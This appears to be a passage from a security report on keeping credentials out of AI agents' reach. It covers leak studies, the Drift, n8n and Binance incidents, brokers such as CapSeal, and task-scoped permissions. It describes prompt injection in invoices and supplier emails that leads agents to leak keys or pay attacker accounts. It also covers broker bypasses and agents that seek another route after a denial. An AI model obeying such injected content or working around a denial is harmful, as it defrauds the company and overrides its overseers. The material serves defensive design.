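Propagation is the copying that follows, and most of it is automatic. Kenney and colleagues name six kinds of place where a copy can end up. For Ruiz's key they would look something like this:

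| Where a copy remains | How the key gets there | Who might read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model context | The runtime sends the earlier messages along with each new call to the model | The model's provider, and anyone who can get the model to repeat it |
| Conversation history | The platform saves the chat | Anyone who can open or export the chat |
| Execution logs | The runtime records prompts and tool calls | Engineers, security staff and any outside monitoring service |
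| Memory and vector stores (databases that find text by meaning) | The agent saves a note about how it fixed the login | Later sessions, perhaps for other clerks |
| Generated code | The agent writes a script that contains the key | Anyone with access to the script |
| Error payloads | A failed request comes back with the key still in it | Whoever receives the error reports |

Several of these copies can exist before the agent sends its first request to the purchase-order system. If Ruiz notices the mistake and deletes the message, that may remove the copy in the conversation history, but it won't remove the others.

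The trigger is whatever causes the agent to disclose or misuse the key, such as a prompt injection in an invoice, a malicious reply from a tool, or an attempt to extract the agent's standing instructions. It can also be an ordinary model error, as when the agent quotes the saved note in an email to a supplier. Someone who can already read the logs can get the key from them without a trigger.

In the execution stage, the damage depends on what the key permits. The agent only needed to look up orders, but a key from an old setup email may well allow editing them too, because whoever set up the system needed that permission. Anyone who finds the key could then edit orders as well.

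Persistence means that the key keeps working outside the agent. A thief can use it from any machine, even after the company ends Ruiz's session or switches off the agent. To stop the thief, someone has to know that the key leaked and revoke it in the purchase-order system.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a company can eliminate introduction and propagation by design if no reusable credential enters the text the model sees or the environment its code can read. Execution and persistence need other controls, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation it has permission to perform.

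### Skills that print their secrets

Ruiz could see the key in the chat, but many leaks start in code that the user never reads. Agent skills are a common source. A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with some scripts to run, that teaches an agent a new task. Skills often run on the user's machine, where they can read any credentials that the agent's software can read.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. It contained 170,226 skills, from which they drew a random sample of 17,022. They narrowed the sample in three steps:

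1. **Static analysis.** A keyword search found nothing related to credentials in 8,343 skills, which the researchers set aside. In the rest, they checked whether the instructions told the agent to do something with a credential, and whether the code passed one to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156 candidates.
2. **Sandbox runs.** They ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill, so they could recognise any that escaped. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the content it read. Signs of a leak appeared in 1,427 skills.
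3. **Manual review.** Three of the researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. Sending a key to the service it belongs to is normal, and 907 skills had done only what they declared and needed to do.

That left 520 skills, about 3% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 437 had issues because their developers were careless, and the other 83 were malicious. The careless group had 1,371 issues, and 1,007 of them came from debug logging, a category that also includes some credentials exposed in API responses. Those 1,007 make up 73.5% of the careless group's issues and 59% of all issues.

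Debug logging is so harmful here because the agent's runtime captures everything a script prints, including error messages, and passes it to the model like any other tool result. When a person runs the same script, the output goes to a terminal window that usually nobody else sees. If a developer printed a token to check that the login worked and forgot to delete the line, the token enters the model's context, and from there it can reach the other places in the table. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token this way. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in the sandbox with an indirect prompt injection.

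They also report that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal execution, but their classification suggests that fewer do so reliably. In 237 skills, the credential leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and they counted those skills as vulnerable because the injected instruction extracted it.

Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were credentials that developers had written directly into the code. About 72% of these had signs of AI assistance in the code's change history. Without the same figure for skills in general, we can't tell whether AI tools made the mistake more likely. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people maintain. Deleting a key from the original doesn't delete it from the forks, so the only dependable remedy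 is to revoke it at the service that issued it.

A company can't use the 3% figure to estimate how many of its own connectors leak. The sample comes from one marketplace, and it counts a skill that nobody installs the same as a popular one. An enterprise platform may allow only reviewed connectors, or run scripts in containers that hold no credentials. But private code doesn't necessarily contain fewer secrets. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, says internal code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. The marketplace study also used fake credentials in its sandbox, so it can't show how many real ones anyone stole.

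The explanation of debug logging applies to enterprise platforms better than the percentages do. Any platform that feeds a script's printed output back to a model has this problem, whether the script came from a marketplace or the company's own developers.

### Counting exposed secrets

For public code as a whole, the largest count comes from GitGuardian, which scans what developers upload to GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts the number of new secrets in public commits during 2025 at 28,649,024, up 34% on the year before. (A commit is a saved set of changes to code.)

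Public commits grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The 34% rise is calculated from a figure of roughly 21 million for 2024, but the previous edition reported 23,770,171, as quoted by Kenney and colleagues. Measured from that original figure, the rise is about 21%. GitGuardian may have changed its method and recounted the earlier year.

Kenney and colleagues call such figures a vendor measurement, not a census. The total depends on which patterns the detectors recognise, how they treat duplicates and whether anyone checks that a key still works. GitGuardian says that for about 46% of the secrets it rates as critical, the issuing service offers no way to check. A company therefore can't learn from the count how many working keys are available to thieves, let alone how many they have used.

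GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and partly blames documentation that tells users to put them there. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, nearly 20% of the secrets in those files were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which typically include a password. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026, so a company can't assume that an old leak is harmless.

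Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that keys end up in those files because some services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth. For those services, the user often has to supply a long-lived API key, typically in a configuration file.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the source of the claim that over half of MCP servers rely on static keys. Skverer, who works for the security vendor Astrix, collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in each README. About 53% of the servers used API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify a further 26.4%. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than 4,000 servers. A README also describes only what a server asks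 for, and a company may have set it up differently.

Two groups have since tested live servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 of them through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and tested 414 servers in July 2026. Both measured how a client logs in to the server, whereas Skverer mostly measured the keys that the server needs for other services. The results therefore can't simply replace Skverer's number:

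| Study | What it measured | Static key or token | OAuth | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Credentials that servers ask for, according to their READMEs | about 53% | 8.5% | 26.4% unclear; about 12% need none |
| Zhou and colleagues | How clients log in to live servers | 29% | 30.45% | 40.55% have no authentication |
| Padilla | How clients log in to live servers | no separate figure | 8.2% | 91.8% lack OAuth, whatever else they use |

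The two live studies report very different results on OAuth, probably because they found their servers in different places. Many of the servers may also be experiments. More than 40% of the servers in one of Padilla's scans had disappeared three days later, and most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations.

One company had mistakenly left its internal server for customer records open to the internet. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and addresses. An attacker doesn't need to steal a key in a case like this, because the server already has access to the records and accepts queries from anyone.

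### The Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies connected Drift to their own systems, mainly Salesforce, where many keep their customer records, and Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from one company after another. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

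The stolen credentials were the access and refresh tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft says on its Trust Center that the intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later took the tokens from Drift's AWS environment. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained why the tokens were there or how the intruder got them.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory, that the intruder used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The data included support cases, customer accounts and user details. On 9 August, the intruder also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Those tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone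 had specifically connected to Drift, not to others in the same company.

After the export, the intruder searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think this was the main purpose of the theft. Support cases are an obvious place to look because a customer with a login problem may well include the key in the question, as Ruiz did. One stolen token could therefore expose credentials for systems that Drift had never been connected to.

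Revocation took several rounds:

- On 20 August, twelve days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after its investigation confirmed on 28 August that they were compromised, too. That was almost three weeks after the intruder had used them.
- Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens all at once, and took Drift offline on 5 September. It came back on 16 September.
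- Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves, in that service.

The last two items show a practical advantage of OAuth. Salesloft could cancel the tokens for all its customers by changing its own client keys. If a customer had created an API key elsewhere, Salesloft could only ask the customer to act. Either way, each customer had to find and replace the AWS keys and passwords in the stolen records.

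No published account describes the intruder manipulating Drift's model. The theft would have worked equally well against a conventional program that stored the same tokens, so existing advice on protecting stored tokens applies directly. Drift held so many tokens because it was useful to customers only when they connected it to their data.

### The n8n flaws

n8n is an automation platform on which companies build workflows and agents. Many run it on their own servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* lists Google Drive, Salesforce, OpenAI and the pipelines that build and release a company's software among the things it connects to. A single n8n server can therefore hold keys to much of a company's business.

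CVE-2026-21858, a flaw in n8n that became public in January 2026, received the maximum severity score of 10. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21858 Detail*, it allowed a remote attacker without an account to read files on the server through certain form-based workflows, exposing sensitive information stored there. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns in *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) that code for exploiting this flaw and two others was already public. Some of that code combined two of the flaws to let someone without an account run commands on the server.

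An attacker who can run commands with an automation platform's own privileges can probably read the credentials it stores, even if they are encrypted, and gain access to whatever the company had connected. The platform has to use those credentials while nobody is present to type a password, so its software must be able to decrypt them.

It is much less clear how many credentials anyone took. Cyera, the security company that disclosed the flaw, estimated that 100,000 servers were potentially exposed. A server was at risk only if it ran one of the affected kinds of form. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes unauthorized access only as a possibility. Unlike the Drift case, this one has no confirmed list of stolen credentials or affected companies.

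n8n had fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, which it released on 18 November 2025, about seven weeks before the disclosure. It kept quiet during that time so that customers could update before attackers learned of the problem. It upgraded the servers it hosts itself, and told everyone else to install the new version. That closes the hole, but does nothing about a key that somebody has already copied. n8n's advice to affected users didn't include replacing stored credentials, and the Canadian alert's main recommendation was likewise to upgrade. A company that had run a vulnerable form on the open internet would have good reason to go further and replace every credential on that server, at each of the services concerned. With dozens of connections this can take days, and some workflows will stop until somebody enters the new key.

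### The internal AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim. Binance published its first incident report on 3 November. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarizes the report in detail.

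The attackers already controlled one employee's computer. On 20 October they used it and an internal AI tool to take over two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy containers (packaged programs that a company can start on its servers). NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* describes the credential for this as a container deployment token. The attackers used it to reach the internal service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

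Reports differ on what the tool gave the hackers. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says they took over the engineers' wallets. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) refers instead to the engineers' systems, and The Block refers to their devices. Systems or devices fit the rest of the account better, since the money left the company's own wallets nine days later.

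The reports also don't make clear what kind of tool it was. Binance's statement refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool. The attackers may have given instructions to an agent or taken over an ordinary program with wide access to employees' machines. In either case, someone who controlled one employee's computer could use the tool to reach two others. A company with a similar tool would want to know whose permissions the tool uses when an employee gives it a command.

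Earlier in this campaign, in June, one of Binance's wallet engineers installed a tampered program while setting up an AI coding tool. The security team noticed, replaced the device and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. According to ITPro, the same engineer's system was one of the two that the attackers took over in October.

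The Binance attackers reached the deployment token nine days before they used it. If the token had been valid for only an hour, it would have expired by 29 October, though with control of the engineer's device they might have been able to request a new one. The transfers took under four hours, from 20:05 to 23:56 UTC. After the theft, Binance decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials and tokens, replaced their devices, and rebuilt the wallet system, the internal AI tools and the access controls. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

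## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Ruiz pasted the key into the chat, and it spread because the agent needed the key itself to log in. A credential broker is a trusted component that holds secrets and authenticates the agent's requests, so the agent never sees the secrets. An administrator connects the purchase-order system once, on a settings page, and the agent can then look up orders without the key being in the chat, its scripts or its environment variables.

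### One request through a broker

The administrator stores the key as part of a connector, a record that pairs the secret with one permitted destination, such as orders.example. The record also specifies where in the request the key belongs. Looking up purchase order 4471 then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent names the connector, "purchase-orders", and describes the request it wants to make. It supplies no key.
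2. The broker checks that this agent may use this connector and that the request is going to orders.example. Stricter brokers also check the operation.
3. The broker adds the key to the request, usually in a header, which is a labelled line that travels with a web request.
4. The broker sends the request to orders.example over an encrypted connection.
5. The purchase-order system replies. The broker removes any credential that appears in the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

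Many command-line programs don't use connectors. They read a key from an environment variable and put it in the request themselves. For these programs, the broker can supply a placeholder and replace it with the real key as the request leaves. Docker does this in its agent sandboxes, where the agent finds only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". A proxy outside the sandbox checks whether the request matches a known service and, if so, puts the real key in the correct header.

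The destination check in the second step is called destination binding. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to send the purchase-order key to an attacker's server. The agent may well try, but the broker attaches the key only to requests for orders.example, so the attacker receives a request with no key or only a useless placeholder.

An attacker who takes full control of the agent can still send requests through the broker but can't steal the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that works this way, in which a separate container beside each agent holds the keys and limits the number and size of the agent's requests. An audit of the agents had found credentials scattered across shell start-up files, project settings files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

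### Environment variables, vaults and short-lived tokens

A broker is one of four common ways to give an agent access to a system. They differ mainly in what an attacker who controls the agent can take away and use elsewhere:

| Method | What the agent's environment contains | What an attacker can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The key, from the start | A key that works anywhere until someone revokes it |
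| Fetching from a vault at run time | The key, once the agent has fetched it | The same key, or a temporary one if the vault creates those |
| Short-lived token | A token with a narrow scope | A token that works for minutes, or is useless without a matching private key |
| Broker | A connector name or placeholder | Nothing that works elsewhere |

Environment variables are popular because they are easy to use. Kim and colleagues note that many agent frameworks guide developers to store unencrypted API keys in them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that these variables also attract thieves because they hold the secrets for several services in one place that any script can read, and because reading them leaves no trace in the file-access records that might reveal the theft of a key file.

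A vault, or secrets manager, protects the key in storage and lets a company replace it in one place. Once the agent has fetched the key, though, a forgotten debugging line can still print it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) rated ten existing designs on several properties, including whether they stop a compromised agent from obtaining the secret. HashiCorp's published pattern for agents using its Vault product failed on this point. Two designs that keep credentials outside the agent, Aegis and IronClaw, passed. The ratings are based on public documentation, and Yu and colleagues were comparing these designs with their own protocol.

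Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also describes a broker, but this one issues tokens to agents instead of hiding them. Each token is short-lived, covers only the current sub-task, and works only for the running program with the right workload identity. The drawback is that stopping an agent is harder. OpenAI warns that a broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but those it has already issued remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. If the broker attaches the key itself, disabling the connector should be enough to stop the agent.

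Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, objects that a key hidden from the model is still a bearer token that someone could steal from the broker. Ganesan would give each agent a separate private key for each service, kept in secure hardware that never releases it, and use that key to obtain short-lived tokens. Nobody has built the full design yet, and it falls back on a broker for services that don't support this kind of login. Many services behind MCP servers still accept only an API key, so companies will probably need brokers for a long time, though they can use short-lived tokens wherever a service offers them.

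### Testing Corvic Security Vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker sold by their employer, on a working platform, using their own account. Code that an agent runs on this platform receives a list of connector names but no secret values.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two sets of probes from inside the sandbox where such code runs, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They fixed the expected outcome of every probe beforehand.

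The positive control tested whether the vault logs the agent in. Code in the sandbox requested the current user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity. The negative controls tested whether the key was also sent elsewhere. The code called three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained an authorization header or anything shaped like a token. The code also called OpenAI's API, which rejected the request because it had no credential, even while the GitHub connector was attached.

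Both kinds of control are necessary, because a sandbox with no network access would pass every negative control, and a vault that added the key to every outgoing request would pass the positive control.

The researchers also searched the sandbox for secrets and found none in its 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs commonly keep credentials. A request to GitHub had no authorization header when their code prepared it, so the vault must add the header later, where the code cannot read it. They tried the internal addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can obtain credentials for the server they run on, and both attempts timed out.

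All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. Its settings put the key in the authorization header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored each connector's function and security separately, and they report this as a functional failure that disclosed nothing.

The failure also weakens some of the other results. The file search and the cloud check took place only in the FRED experiment, where no authenticated call succeeded, so finding no key there is weaker evidence than finding none while a connector is known to work.

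Sixteen hand-picked probes can catch a gross failure, but the researchers left several likely attacks untested:

- **Redirects.** A permitted destination can tell the caller to try another address. If the broker follows with the key still attached, the key goes to a host that nobody approved.
- **DNS rebinding.** An attacker who controls a web name can point it at a different machine after the broker has checked it.
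- **Token renewal.** The experiments didn't cover whether someone could capture an OAuth token while the platform refreshes it.
- **A hostile destination.** The broker sends the real key to the permitted host, so an attacker who has taken over that host receives it.

They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts stored secrets, how well it separates one customer from another, or whether its audit logs are complete. They didn't run a standard set of prompt-injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault either, though they name this test as the most valuable next one.

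### CapSeal

Destination binding alone is a coarse limit, because one finance system may accept payment requests, approvals and changes to supplier records at the same host. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, limit the agent to particular actions. CapSeal is a prototype broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. It grants capabilities, each of which lets the agent perform one narrow kind of action with a secret it can't read. Submitting a payment request would involve six stages:

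1. The agent registers a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the invoice agent.
2. The agent asks for a capability, for instance to send payment requests to one address at finance.example using the finance key.
3. The broker checks the company's policy and then grants the capability, refuses it or demands further approval.
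4. If the broker grants it, the agent receives a handle, which it submits together with the details of the payment.
5. The broker checks the handle and the details, adds the key and sends the request.
6. The broker produces cryptographic evidence of the transaction for the audit log.

The handle works only in the session and on the connection the broker issued it for, and only until it expires or the agent uses up its quota of calls. Each request must also include a recent timestamp, a value the agent has never used before, and a higher sequence number than the last request. So someone who finds a handle in a log can't use it from another machine or replay an old request.

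For web requests, the broker checks the method, host, path and size, and rejects any authorization header the agent supplies. It can also check the body against a schema, which lists the fields a valid request may contain. The invoice company could leave bank details out of the schema for payment requests, so that the finance system always pays the account on file, even if the agent receives an instruction to use a new one.

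CapSeal also handles SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote servers. Developers often take the shortcut of connecting the agent to a helper program that holds the SSH key and signs logins on request. The agent never sees the key, but it can log in wherever the key works. CapSeal instead runs the command itself, and only if the server, user name and form of the command match the capability. It also checks the server's cryptographic identity, in case someone has redirected the connection to another machine.

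Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that give the agent its secret directly. They used fixed prompts and scripted drivers on local web and SSH servers:

| Measure | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web tests in which the API key leaked | 100% | 0% |
| SSH tests in which the key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorized use of a credential, web and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, web and SSH | 100% | 100% |

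Only the first row shows a difference, and that result was almost certain in advance because an agent can't reveal a key it never had. The third row matters more for judging CapSeal, because its limits on actions distinguish it from a simpler broker. Neither baseline misused a credential, so this test can't show whether those limits prevent misuse. A fairer test would use attacks that succeed against an agent that is given the key directly.

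CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have administrator access to the machine. An attacker with that access could read the key from the broker's memory.

### What three platforms document

n8n, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how their platforms store and inject credentials. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and the details differ in ways that matter to a customer.

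The automation platform n8n acts as the broker itself. According to *Set a custom encryption key*, n8n creates a random key on first launch and uses it to encrypt credentials before saving them to the database. n8n's *Use external secret stores* describes an enterprise option to keep secrets in an outside store, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, and load them when needed. n8n inserts these secrets only into credential fields, so the author of a workflow can't place one in the text of an email. By default, users across the installation can use credentials that draw on a connected vault, but an administrator can restrict the vault to one project.

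n8n also lets a company list the web domains that may receive a credential, but some of its AI features ignored the list until recently. MITRE's *n8n* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, and GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) both describe how an employee with permission to use a shared credential, but not to see it, could make n8n send the secret to an outside server. n8n has fixed the flaw in the MITRE entry, which affected its AI Agents feature. Destination binding works only if every feature that can send a request enforces it.

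Anthropic keeps each end user's credentials in a separate vault, and its API never returns a stored secret. For credentials that a program reads from an environment variable, the customer can list the permitted hosts and choose whether Anthropic inserts the secret into headers, the request body or both, which is the default.

Allowing substitution in the request body, rather than only in headers, can expose the key. Suppose the agent may write to a shared notes service and follows an injected instruction to copy the placeholder into a page. If the customer has allowed body substitution, the platform would replace the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. Other people, or the agent itself, could then read the key on the page. Destination binding wouldn't prevent this, because the notes service is on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic describes the body as the broader exposure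 and headers alone as the narrower configuration.

Anthropic replaces placeholders with the real secrets only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges a stored secret for a session token, the token comes back into the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises customers to do that exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Programs that use the secret in a calculation fail. For example, AWS's request-signing scheme computes a signature from the secret, so a program that has only the placeholder produces the wrong signature.

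OpenAI's *Shell* describes the hosted containers where OpenAI's models can run commands. The containers have no outbound network access by default. An administrator first approves a list of domains, and a developer can then attach a secret to one of them. The model and the container receive a name such as $API_KEY, and a separate component inserts the real value for that domain only.

OpenAI's sample code sends the secret to an echo service and asks the model to report what it sees. OpenAI says raw secrets don't appear in anything the model can see, but doesn't explain what removes the key from the echoed reply. A customer could check whether the key reaches the model by running the example with a worthless key.

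### Many secrets in one place

A broker that holds credentials for forty systems is a more attractive target than any single agent. The thefts from Drift's token store showed the danger of a similar concentration. Encrypting the credentials helps if someone steals only the database, but a broker that runs unattended, such as n8n, must keep the decryption key where it can access it.

n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* shows how hard it can be to recover. n8n now uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the credentials, and a master key, called the instance key, encrypts the data key. An administrator can replace the data key with one click, though n8n re-encrypts each existing record only when someone next updates it. The instance key is permanent. If someone steals it, the company has to move to a new database and a new installation, and then replace every stored credential at the service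 that issued it. Otherwise, a thief with the old key and an old copy of the database could still read credentials that work.

Yu and colleagues propose a protocol that doesn't store the unlocking key with the secrets. When the agent tries to submit a payment, Ruiz sees the exact operation on a trusted device and approves it with a passkey, a credential that stays on the device and works after a fingerprint or PIN check. That approval both signs the operation and produces the key that unlocks the stored secret. A thief who copies the broker's storage gets only encrypted data, and a manipulated agent can't change the amount after Ruiz approves it.

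In their benchmark, this added 0.76 milliseconds per call. They simulated the passkey in software, so the figure excludes the far longer time a person would need to read and approve a request. For frequent, low-risk operations, Ruiz could sign a standing grant that covers repeated use until it expires. The invoice that arrives at three in the morning would need one. The broker would then presumably have to keep the unlocking key for as long as the grant lasted, which would bring back some of the original problem. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who can read the broker's memory while it uses a secret can steal the secret. They recommend running the broker in hardware that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine.

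### A hidden key has the same permissions

A key permits the same operations whether an agent holds it or a broker does. If an old setup key allows editing purchase orders, the agent can ask the broker to edit them, and a broker that checks only the destination will send the request.

Kenney and colleagues try to express what a vault improves by scoring eight threats before and after its introduction. Each score multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements or probabilities, and the experts in this case work for the vendor:

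| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A key goes to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 |
| An attacker finds a key in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A key leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
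| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

The order is more credible than the exact numbers. The scores for wrong destinations and exposed keys each fall by 80%, and the Corvic experiments partly support those reductions. The score for excess permissions hardly changes, because the vault doesn't narrow what a key permits. Kenney and colleagues lower the score for prompt injection by about half, but none of their experiments tested how often an injected instruction still succeeds.

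The drop in score from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets looks optimistic. A vault gives Ruiz a better way to connect a system, but Ruiz can still paste a key into the chat when a connection fails. The low score seems to depend on measures like those Kenney and colleagues recommend, which are that platforms detect and block keys in chat messages and offer a one-click way to create a connector. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists mediated use among the requirements for separating credentials from agents, meaning that requests must go through the intermediary. A copy of the key in the chat lets the agent bypass that intermediary.

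The other dependency the survey names is operation binding, which means that an approval covers one specific operation. Most brokers don't have it. When the invoice agent submits a request to pay the new bank account given in the small print, the request names the correct connector and is addressed to the correct host, so the broker adds the key and sends it.

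## Limiting what an agent may do with valid access

A program can misuse valid access without anyone stealing a key or forging an identity. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare let it write anywhere in that file's directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

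The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write, so Hardy calls it a confused deputy.

Programming the compiler to refuse writes to the billing file would have meant updating the compiler for every new sensitive file. Blocking writes to the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. To send debugging output to the billing file, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer didn't have.

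### A supplier's email

Suppose a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed and asks the company to pay €4,000 into the new account. The supplier can't submit payment requests, but the invoice agent can. If the model follows the email, the agent uses the company's authority to submit a request on behalf of someone who isn't authorized to make one.

As in the case of the instruction hidden in an invoice, the token is valid and correctly shows that the agent is acting for Ruiz. Every credential check passes because each one examines the agent, its token or the destination. The request doesn't show who supplied the account number.

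In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. They argue that an authorization decision has to consider together who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. The accounts mailbox is relevant to both questions because the agent has permission to read it and any outsider can write to it.

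Zhou and Zhang add that a source can inform a decision without having the power to authorize it. The agent may take the invoice number and due date from the supplier's email, but the email can't authorize a new bank account, which at most companies requires a separate check by a person.

A payment tool that accepts only a reference to a supplier record would apply Hardy's remedy and have the same effect as leaving bank details out of CapSeal's schema. But in Hardy's example, a programmer decided which authority the compiler should use for each write, whereas the agent's model chooses the supplier record as it runs. It could choose the wrong one, so the company needs limits that hold even when the model chooses badly.

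### Permissions for one task

A task-scoped grant gives the invoice agent only the access its current task needs and ends with the task, whereas the agent's role covers everything it might need in a year. For the morning's backlog, the company might let the agent read the twelve invoices that arrived before nine and look up the matching orders. The agent could then submit one payment request per invoice until noon, to the account on file and for no more than the order's value. An injected instruction to collect old contracts from the mailbox would fail, even if the agent's role allowed it.

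The scope "payments.submit" can't express most of these limits. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension whose more granular permissions can include details such as the payee and the amount.

Some of a policy's detail can still get lost before it reaches the system that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, and the structured policy records this correctly. The software that issues the credential then reduces it to a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and may deliver a different document to someone else. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy permits. A company therefore has to test what its credentials allow, because reviewing the policy won't reveal the gap.

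The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. The invoice agent could look up twelve orders one by one or export the whole order database to an outside analysis service. If the lookups would be enough, a grant that exactly fits the export is much too broad. Zhou and Zhang express the rule as *A(π) ⊆ G*, meaning that the permissions *A(π)* required by a plan *π* should be a subset of the current grant *G*. The agent should look for an adequate plan that meets this condition before it asks for more access. Since it may have to explore before it can plan, they suggest authorizing limited exploration first and any expansion of access separately.

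*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every operation an agent might invent, so it's more practical to limit the resources it can reach. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. The invoice agent has only four connections, so the company can probably limit both its operations and its resources. For a general office assistant, limits on resources may be the only ones anyone can maintain.

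Granting an agent narrow access reduces the harm it can do but doesn't keep it on its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than the task requires. By design, agents also look for another way to reach the goal when someone denies a request. That is useful if the person objected to a particular file, but not if they objected to the goal.

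### Checking each call outside the model

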